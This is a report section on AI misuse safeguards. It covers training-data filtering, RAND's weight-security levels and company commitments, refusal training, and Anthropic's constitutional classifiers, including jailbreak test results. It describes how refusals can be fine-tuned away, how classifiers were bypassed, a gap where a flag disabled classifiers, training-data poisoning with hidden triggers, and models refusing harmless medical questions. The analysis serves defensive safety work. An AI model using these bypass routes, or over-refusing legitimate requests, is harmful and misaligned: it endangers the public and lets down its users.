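Another objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove a dangerous part without harming the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but answer that raising the cost of an attack still stops most realistic attackers. The protein results weaken this argument, since almost anyone can afford $80. The argument is stronger where the fine-tuning data is scarce or requires an expert to assemble.

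### Knowledge and tendencies

All the experiments above removed specialised knowledge. Filtering out toxic language has worked less well, and models trained that way have sometimes been easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which had been trained on text filtered to remove harmful content. The filtered models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour, and prompts containing a series of bad examples could also elicit it.

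O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference depends on how much a model has to know. A laboratory technique is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the technique. Being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn either from ordinary text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between broad domains of knowledge and narrower behaviours.

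To prevent misbehaviour by the model itself, Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers. On the evidence so far, this is more likely to keep a model ignorant of particular methods than to make it less inclined to deceive.

### How the knowledge gets back in

Filters miss some hazardous material, and a model can learn from what remains. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrase in them. In their tests, even a small rise in the filter's error rate made it much less effective. A developer can compensate by also removing borderline material, but the model loses some general ability.

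Developers also have difficulty telling in advance which filter is good. In Chen and colleagues' tests on artificial documents, the best classifier was a large model given a written definition of harmful content. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

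Users can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the summary of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented the models from using the summaries this way, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They add that anyone able to find the right text could read it, so the model would provide limited extra help. This is less reassuring if the model can find the text itself and explain it to a novice.

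Many dangerous subjects are also useful. The chemical plant in the opening example could stop taking samples because nobody needed the result, but vaccine researchers need virology and network defenders need to understand attacks. The Frontier Model Forum expects that removing all such material would make a model much less useful in science, medicine and security. The problem is probably worst for cyberattacks and automated AI research, which rely on the same programming skills that AI companies sell.

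One answer is to offer two versions of a model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes how researchers at AE Studio confined each of four subjects to its own removable set of weights. A single training run yielded 16 possible models, one for each combination of subjects kept or removed. In models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a subject worked about as well as filtering it out of the training data and was about as hard to reverse. Giving the public the reduced version is substitution in the hierarchy of controls. But the complete version still exists, so the developer has to guard it and decide who may use it. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models.

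A capable model might also infer what the filter removed. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimization techniques to help with a harmful synthesis. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering, which has so far worked better on larger models, could become less effective once models can learn a subject from a few stray examples. They argue that even then, a model that had to work out an answer would produce more reasoning for monitors to inspect. O'Brien is more pessimistic about open-weight models, writing on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". The experiments cannot settle this, because the largest language model of known size in them has 6.9 billion weights and was not competitive even with other open models of that size.

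### What companies report

Several companies report some filtering. OpenAI's 2025 documentation for GPT-5 describes reducing personal information in the training data and using classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. O'Brien and colleagues also cite 2025 documents from Meta and Anthropic, and Rathi and Radford cite one from Google DeepMind. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in August 2025, they found none that explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

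These are descriptions of past practice, and Anthropic's weapons filter was an experiment. The closest thing to a commitment is in one company's safety framework, which METR (2025) reproduces. The framework requires safety mitigations "such as training data filtering" when the company proceeds with development or deployment, so the company could choose a different one.

Filtering is also difficult to promise in a safety framework that adds safeguards only after testing a trained model, because the developer would then have to retrain the model from scratch. Adding the missing material back to a filtered model is much easier, and Rathi and Radford found that a developer could do it fairly efficiently. A useful commitment would therefore be to filter by default and restore a subject only for users who need it. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that developers relied more on safeguards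 applied after release, which they could implement and assess more reliably.

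## Protecting model weights from theft

Most safeguards that companies add after training operate on the companies' own servers. A classifier can block only the requests that pass through it, and a company can close only accounts on its own service. Someone who copies the model's weights to another computer escapes both, so these safeguards give little protection unless the weights are secure.

### What a thief gains

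In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American nonprofit research organisation RAND worked out what someone would need to use a stolen model. They would need computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. They would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves. Training a model costs far more, and RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

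A stolen model keeps any protections built into its weights, mainly refusal training and any gaps in its knowledge left by data filtering. But a thief can fine-tune the copy to undo these protections, and the filtering experiments suggest that this takes little compute. The loss is also permanent, so if researchers later find that the model is more dangerous than anyone thought, the company can add safeguards only to its own copy.

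According to RAND, at least one leading model has already leaked irreversibly, and a second case is debatable. RAND cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. It excludes models whose developers published the weights on purpose, since guarding particular copies of those weights is pointless.

Weights are easier to guard than most of an AI company's secrets because they are so large. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and it is much easier to put a physical barrier around a single file of that size than around an architecture that an engineer can memorize. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes a similar contrast with research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people, and which someone can give away in a brief conversation.

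### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and asked how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each of its security levels describes the protection needed against one class. Broadly, a measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

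| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people |
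| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If layers are independent, their failure probabilities multiply, as in a chemical plant. But a thief, unlike a leaking valve, can choose where to attack. If there are *n* independent routes to the weights and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

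1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a thief has ten independent routes to the weights, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 40%. Halving the risk on one route lowers the total only to about 39%. RAND similarly warns that strong defences against malicious code do not compensate for weak ones against bribery, and that a forgotten copy of the weights can make all the other defences useless.

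The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has published failure rates for them like those engineers assign to valves and alarms. RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), whose first revision came out in May, is an attempt to specify level 5 in detail. Its references include American government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets and for blocking stray radio signals, which suggests how far level 5 is from an ordinary data centre.

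### Which measures are barriers and which are rules

Weight security is a bundle of measures from two different tiers, and most of the barriers in it still need somebody to do something.

| Measure | Tier | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Engineering | Decide what may cross the gap |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Engineering | Set the limit, and leave it alone |
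| Encryption of stored weights | Engineering | Guard the keys |
| Confidential computing (hardware that shields weights while they are in use) | Engineering | Choose which software may use the weights |
| Interface that prevents copying | Engineering | Review its code |
| Approval by two or more people | Administrative | Examine each request properly |
| Background checks and insider-threat programmes | Administrative | Notice warning signs and act on them |
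| Monitoring for unusual access | Administrative, because of its human step | Respond to alerts in time |

The limit on outgoing data is perhaps the purest engineering control in the table. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the building. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to get the weights out, whether or not anyone noticed the break-in. But answers to customers count toward the same limit. If the company has to raise it to a terabyte a day to serve them, the thief needs only two days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

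Software can enforce the two-person rule by withholding the weights until a second person approves their release. The rule then resembles a barrier because an employee cannot skip the approval, but the software cannot make the second person consider the request carefully. Bridges and Clark, in their work on chemical plants, give no credit for a check by a colleague in the same workgroup. By that standard, a second approver from the same workgroup adds almost no protection, and the company should pick one from another department with a reason to refuse.

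RAND's higher security levels rely less on rules and more on barriers, much as the hierarchy of controls recommends. At level 3, the company should enforce its security policies through code instead of trusting staff to comply. At level 4, RAND no longer trusts software at the most critical points and wants the protection built into hardware.

### Where barriers rest on staff procedure

Level 5 nevertheless includes some of the strictest staff rules, such as a ban on connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a running service. The network stays isolated only as long as technicians obey that rule, and they will be most tempted to break it when the service is down. Even a USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer, and RAND mentions one on sale for $180.

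The breach of LastPass, a password manager built around encryption, shows the same dependence. According to RAND, it began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier, but nobody had installed it.

Even the rule that weights stay on servers depends on staff following it. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. A company that does this fails to meet RAND's level 2, however secure its data centre is.

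Employees are also best placed to defeat these barriers deliberately. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, yet level 2 offers no protection against them. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered that limit unnecessary or impractical. An interface that prevents copying eases this conflict, because staff can work with the model without being able to take the weights.

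Weight security as a whole ranks below a well-designed machine guard in the hierarchy of controls, because administrators and executives can disable it. It still ranks well above a usage policy, because ordinary users cannot disable it.

### What three companies promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the most specific of the three about measures. It lists encryption of weights in storage and in transit, multifactor login, approval by several people, detailed logs, and building inspections. OpenAI runs models in sealed-off environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default. It also screens and trains its staff and monitors them for unusual activity. These measures come from both tiers. However, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures without naming a RAND level or a class of attacker, so a reader cannot tell whether the company means to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence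 service.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) matches dangerous capabilities to RAND security levels, which indicate the attackers that the weights should withstand. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These are only recommendations, and for the highest level Google DeepMind stresses that the whole field would have to act.

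Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its "ASL-3 protections", an existing package of classifiers, access controls, testing and security measures. ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is easily confused with RAND's level 3, but the two treat insiders differently. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state has compromised, from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must stop. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, though its example is a disgruntled employee, who may not count as sophisticated.

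OpenAI's list would be the easiest for someone with inside access to check item by item. Google DeepMind's levels would be the most useful for judging whether the protection matches the danger. A commitment that combined the two, by naming both the measures and the attacker they are meant to stop, would be stronger than any of the three.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented a much higher level of security as something it would reach by itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The next security standard under that policy was RAND's level 4, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI.

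Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, in two columns of a table. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" now appears only among the recommendations. It applies to models that could help create chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes, and to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic's own column promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research it promises exploratory security projects and close monitoring of its internal work. The July version keeps this division. (The February revision also dropped the company's promise to pause, which a later section covers.)

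Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what every developer does, and if a careful company stops to build defences while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The effort required also mattered. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, emphasised how much work ASL-3 had taken and argued that RAND's level 5 was not currently possible.

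The collective argument has some force for weight security in particular. If three companies have equally capable models and only one reaches level 4, a foreign intelligence service can steal the weights from one of the other two. But the argument fails for a company that is ahead, because its weights are the ones worth stealing. Anthropic allows for this in a separate commitment. If it clearly leads with a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay its work if necessary. A developer also has a commercial interest in keeping its weights, so security should hurt its competitive position less than a pause would. It is unclear whether that interest is large enough to justify the cost of defences against states.

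Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also think Anthropic could have committed to more, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals. Even so, they came to view the revision more favourably. Anthropic had lowered none of its existing protections, and the old policy already let it relax them if competitors did not keep up. They add that the company now commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost is comparable. They think it is better for Anthropic to state its limits honestly than to make a promise it would not have kept.

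Zvi Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reads the new text as containing almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. This criticism is only partly fair for weight security, because Anthropic has publicly committed to keeping the ASL-3 protections. However, that commitment only preserves existing protections and does not automatically require stronger ones as models become more dangerous.

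### What the companies have delivered

Anthropic now puts its more ambitious plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Its record so far is mixed. In February 2026 it set out to choose some exploratory security projects, and by April it had picked two. One was a small-scale trial of extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, shows that the first phase was due on 15 May. On 5 May, the company postponed it to 30 September to free people for more general security work. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

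In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal. It had built prototype environments, measured how much they would reduce productivity and listed the controls it would need, but it had not focused on the physical security in the original goal. It also said it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that the trial had made it less sceptical.

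Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of general security improvements by 1 July 2027. It added data-centre security to the list in October 2026. The public roadmap omits details that could help attackers. The same page gives early 2027 as the earliest plausible date for AI systems that could automate the work of top research teams. The arrival of such systems is one of the points at which Anthropic's own recommendations call for RAND's level 4, and they could arrive several months before the July deadline.

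The best evidence comparing companies is older. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the American government, most of them in 2023. The team broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

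Three of the indicators concerned weights:

- Does the company store and handle them in a secure environment?
- Does it have a programme for detecting insider threats?
- Does it limit access to people whose jobs require it?

The first indicator is mainly about barriers, and the other two are administrative. Weight security had the lowest average score of all eight promises, at 17%, compared with 53% for the companies' overall scores and 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each satisfied two of the three indicators, Google and Amazon each satisfied one, and the other 11 companies satisfied none. Anthropic had described an insider-threat programme but had not shown that it limited access, while OpenAI had shown that it limited access but had not described an insider-threat programme.

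The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results section, but weight security ranks last either way. The difference comes entirely from the software company Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the tables.

A bigger problem is that the scores measure what companies published about their security. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get zero, though the companies had never promised to publish their security measures. Several of them also barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the international review of AI safety research, cites the study as finding that companies showed the lowest commitment to weight security. That goes further than the data, which show only that in 2024 the public had almost no way of knowing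 whether most companies were keeping their promise to protect weights.

### What an outsider can check

Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in full, because doing so would help attackers, so the usual compromise is to publish certificates. OpenAI reports certification to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, and regular SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. The certificate mentioned in Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*, a page on how it keeps its promises, is for ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI in general. Such certificates are decent evidence that a company follows its procedures but poor evidence that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. RAND includes compliance with stricter government standards in levels 3 and 4, but only as one item among dozens.

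Hired attackers provide a more direct test. At level 3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and at level 4 for repeated attempts to steal the weights. A company could publish the result of such a test without revealing the method. But demonstrating a failure rate of 1% or less would take about 300 attempts by elite teams, which nobody will commission. The most capable states also have techniques that the testers do not know about.

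The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence too. A thief only copies the weights, so nothing goes missing. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-equipped states had never become public.

Anthropic commits to sharing its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. About once a year, it also commissions outside reviewers to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures worked. A later section covers the powers of outside auditors.

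Companies could still publish more without helping a thief much. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each of their three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible. A company could state which RAND level it believes it has reached, how many people can read the weights directly, how many must agree before anyone raises the limit on outgoing data, and when an outside team last tried to break in. If the number of people with access rose from 20 to 200 in a year, readers would know that the protection had probably weakened, but a thief would still not know which part of the system to attack.

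## Refusal training and the classifiers around the model

A company that has secured its model's weights still has to let customers use the model, and a few of them may want help with a weapon. Companies mainly try to stop them by training the model to refuse and putting classifiers around it. Refusal training changes how the model behaves, while a classifier is a barrier between the model and the user. In a factory, that difference would usually decide which measure ranked higher.

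### How refusal training works

After pre-training, a model has broad knowledge and no particular tendency to withhold it. Developers add that tendency through further training, usually by combining several methods:

1. People write dangerous requests together with suitable refusals, and the model learns to imitate the refusals.
2. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a scoring model to predict their choices, then uses its scores to reward good answers.
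3. An AI system does the comparing instead, following a written set of principles. This produces far more feedback than people could.
4. Testers attack the model, and the developer trains it to refuse the requests that got through.

No set of examples covers every request, so the model has to generalise, and it may answer dangerous requests or refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the scoring model may be unreliable in situations the human raters never saw. Similarly, training against attacks works best against the kinds of attack the developer tried. The Frontier Model Forum gives medical questions as an example of harmless requests that a model may refuse, and warns that developers can cause this problem while trying to patch weaknesses.

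### Safe design or a trained worker

One can reasonably argue that refusal training belongs near the top of the hierarchy. Like the inherently safe design that Guide 51 puts first, refusals are built into the product, here through the model's weights. They apply to every request without anyone at the company having to switch them on, and a customer cannot remove them the way a worker can remove a face shield.

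But inherently safe design is supposed to remove the hazard, and a model that refuses to explain a synthesis still contains that knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues call this suppression rather than removal, and note that more advanced methods can still extract the knowledge. According to the Frontier Model Forum, fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the training. In this respect refusal training resembles a staff course on confidentiality, since a chemist who has taken the course still knows the recipe and may reveal it to a caller with a convincing story.

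Unlike a worker, a model never gets tired or misses a refresher course. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so wording that gets past it once will probably work for anyone who learns it, until the company changes something. Employees differ more, and a story that fools one may not fool the next.

Refusal training leaves the hazard in place. It works without anyone deciding to apply it, but any user who finds the right wording can defeat it. It counts as an engineering control because, unlike an administrative control, it does not depend on the user's cooperation. It belongs at the bottom of that level because its reliability is closer to a training course's than to a locked door's.

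Public attacks give some idea of how reliable it is. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which Zou and colleagues gathered more than 60,000 successful prompt injections (inputs designed to make a model break its rules) against production models. That total is hard to interpret without the number of failed attempts. Developers' own reports are more informative because they give success rates. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time, and the rate fell only slightly over the period.

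If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5,

which makes *p* about 6.7%. By the standards of the process industry this is respectable, a little better than the 10% that engineers assign to a trained operator answering an alarm. But an alarm in a chemical plant does not sound ten times in an afternoon until the operator gets it wrong. The true chance on a first try may also be lower than 6.7%, because attackers learn from their failures. And prompt injection is not quite the same problem as a customer asking for help with a pathogen, so these figures measure trained resistance in general.

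### How a classifier screens a conversation

Anthropic has published the most detail about its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through. To train them, the developer writes a "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible content, and a language model generates large numbers of examples from it. If a new danger appears, the developer can revise the constitution and generate new examples. The training data also includes a lot of harmless text, so that the classifiers learn not to block it.

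Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt this system in three steps. They first replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request behind it, because an answer can look harmless by itself. Running this classifier on all traffic took a lot of compute, so they then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes, so the probe adds almost no compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics such as biology rather than for attacks.

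A classifier ranks above refusal training because it works much like the light curtain on a factory press, which stops the machine when a hand breaks the beam. It is separate from the hazard, checks every request, and runs without anyone having to decide to use it. A user who gets the model to answer still has to get the answer past the classifier.

A classifier is not as good a control as a steel cage around a machine, because it has to detect a danger before it can block it, and staff have to keep testing that the detection still works.

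The developer also has to decide how suspicious a conversation must be before the classifier blocks it. A strict setting stops more attackers, but also more students and biologists with legitimate questions. Factory workers are tempted to prop open an inconvenient guard, but here the company has the motive to weaken the classifier, because it pays for the computing and loses customers over false refusals.

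### What the tests found

Anthropic's own figures, relayed in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026), suggest that even the early classifiers made a large difference. If the 86% comes from a model that already had refusal training, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past that training. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that the original system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use.

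Paid participants tested four designs by trying to break them. They looked for a single method that would get the guarded model to answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers. An attack counted as a high-risk weakness if it produced more than five answers that each met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

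| Design | Weaknesses found | Testers' queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

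The drop in overhead is the firmest result. If the first design's overhead was close to the original system's 23%, the last design adds less than 1%. A company has much less reason to switch off a safeguard with so little overhead.

The gain in robustness is probably real, but the evidence for it is a small number of discovered weaknesses. If the last design had been no better than the first, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because the team changed the questions and the payments between tests, and the designs guarded different models.

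How much false refusals improved depends on the starting point. The last design refused 0.05% of requests, far below the original 0.38% but closer to the 0.073% refused by the version of the first design in these tests. It also refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Its figure comes from a month in which it ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes justified refusals, so false refusals affected at most one request in 2,000.

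Four attacks on the first design worked on all eight questions, and finding one took an average of 27 hours by the testers' own count. One attack on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, after 100 hours. In the paid tests of the two later designs, nobody found an attack that worked on all eight, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the last design. But experts outside the paid programme found one for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the paid testers' lack of success partly reflects who was testing.

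Government testers have also found weaknesses in classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes those that the American and British AI testing institutes found in the company's early versions. Anthropic patched some of them, and one discovery led it to change its safeguards more fundamentally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. He doubts that even this institute is close to the limit of what attackers could find.

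Mowshowitz also objects to the focus on universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work across most dangerous questions in a field. The rationale for this focus is that building a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs reliable help with all of them. But someone stuck on only one step may need only one good answer. Under the scoring rule above, an attack that fully answered five of the eight questions would not count as a high-risk weakness. The published rates are best read as a measure of how hard it is to get sustained help, and they probably understate how often an attacker gets some help.

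### Exemptions for trusted users

Some people have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who need to discuss pathogen characteristics for vaccine work. Anthropic therefore lets some users use models without the blocking classifiers. According to its ASL-3 safeguards report, staff vet these users by hand, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policy and how it protects its information.

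In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic called this vetting a "compensating control", which is a fair description. The exemption replaces an engineering control with an administrative one. A factory does the same when it gives a maintenance technician a key that overrides the lock on a machine guard. The technician needs the key to do the job, but the protection now depends on who gets a key.

If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier and a 5% chance of passing as a legitimate laboratory, the chance that at least one route works is about 6%. Making the classifier ten times better would lower it only to about 5%, but halving vetting errors would lower it to about 3.5%. As classifiers improve, more of the remaining risk comes from the exemptions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests monitoring exempted users more closely, but accepts that detailed monitoring may be unsuitable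 for those who work with sensitive or classified information.

The largest known gap in Anthropic's classifiers was an unintended exemption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it, based on the company's August report. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off the biological classifiers on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the classifiers off. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concluded that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

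The same flag switched off the logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations that the classifiers would have caught. Process engineers worry about shared causes like this one, where a single setting disabled both the guard and the record that might have revealed the problem. Anthropic later used a model to search everything people had typed on the platforms, and it flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

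Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, and the search gives that view some support. But it also thinks the discovery makes other similar gaps more likely, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without blocking classifiers for biology.

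Neither incident involved a jailbreak. Mowshowitz remarks that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had bypassed them entirely rather than defeated them. Paying people to attack a working classifier cannot reveal this kind of failure. Staff could detect it by sending a harmless trial request through every route to the model and checking that the classifier blocks it.

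### Attackers adapt

The main objection to ranking AI safeguards the way factory guards are ranked is that factory hazards do not adapt to the guards. Engineers can give a relief valve a fixed failure probability because the pressure in a tank does not adapt to the valve's design. People looking for a jailbreak change their methods until one works, and then they can share it. A classifier's failure rate therefore depends on both the classifier and its attackers, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's results with different automated attackers showed.

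This objection is right about the numbers, but it weakens the ranking less. A failure rate from a classifier test may not hold next year, so nobody should rely on it in a formula, and Anthropic declines to guarantee results against "continually adaptive attackers". But rules face the same attackers, and someone planning a mass killing can ignore a usage policy without effort or skill. A classifier at least forces that person to look for a weakness, so the order of the levels holds even though the distance between them is unknown.

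Defenders of classifiers make three further replies. The first is that a safeguard can succeed by making attacks take more effort. Testers of the last design spent 1,736 hours, about ten months of full-time work, and found one high-risk weakness, although the tester who found it needed only 30 hours. A successful attack may also make the model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 as it answered difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. Someone who gets past the classifiers this way may receive confident instructions that are wrong.

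Neither effect is guaranteed to last. Cunningham and colleagues take the gap between 32% and 49% as a sign that attackers can probably find methods that do less damage to the model. Attackers could also automate the search. At one weakness per 198,000 queries, a program that sent 10,000 queries a day would need about three weeks to find one, if its queries were as good as a person's and the company did not close its accounts first. Bengio and colleagues see some evidence that circumventing safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building them. For example, they report that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour.

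The second reply is that companies can repair a classifier quickly. How much this helps depends on two times. Let *F* be the time attackers need to find a new jailbreak after the last repair, and *R* the time the company needs to notice it and fix it. If attackers begin a new search only after each repair, the share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is

*R* / (*F* + *R*).

If attackers need 30 days to find a jailbreak and the company needs 3 to fix it, a working jailbreak exists 9% of the time. If the attackers keep it secret for two months before the company notices, *R* becomes 63 days and the share rises to 68%. Because fixing jailbreaks quickly helps little if they go unnoticed for months, Anthropic pays rewards for reported jailbreaks and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of them. Its 2024 plans also describe retraining the classifiers on each new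 jailbreak and adjusting the model's instructions until a fix is ready.

A classifier is an engineering control that depends unusually heavily on administrative upkeep. It needs staff to keep finding and fixing its weaknesses, whereas a steel guard needs only an occasional inspection. If the company cut that staff, the classifier would keep blocking old attacks but become steadily less effective against new ones.

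The third reply is layering, and its value depends on whether the layers fail together. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with classifiers that read text, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. This fits Yang's finding that a fixed rule backs up a language model better than a second language model does. But the exchanges were recordings, so the test didn't measure what would happen if an attacker tried to fool both layers at once. The contractors' flag is also a reminder that a single setting may turn off layers that look different.

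### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic commits to keeping "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This promise is unusually concrete for a safety framework because it specifies a technical barrier and a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI's promise of "appropriate" security measures has no such point of comparison. Williams and Freund list Anthropic's commitment among the protections that the company will maintain whatever its competitors do. The wording stayed the same from version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, through four revisions up to July.

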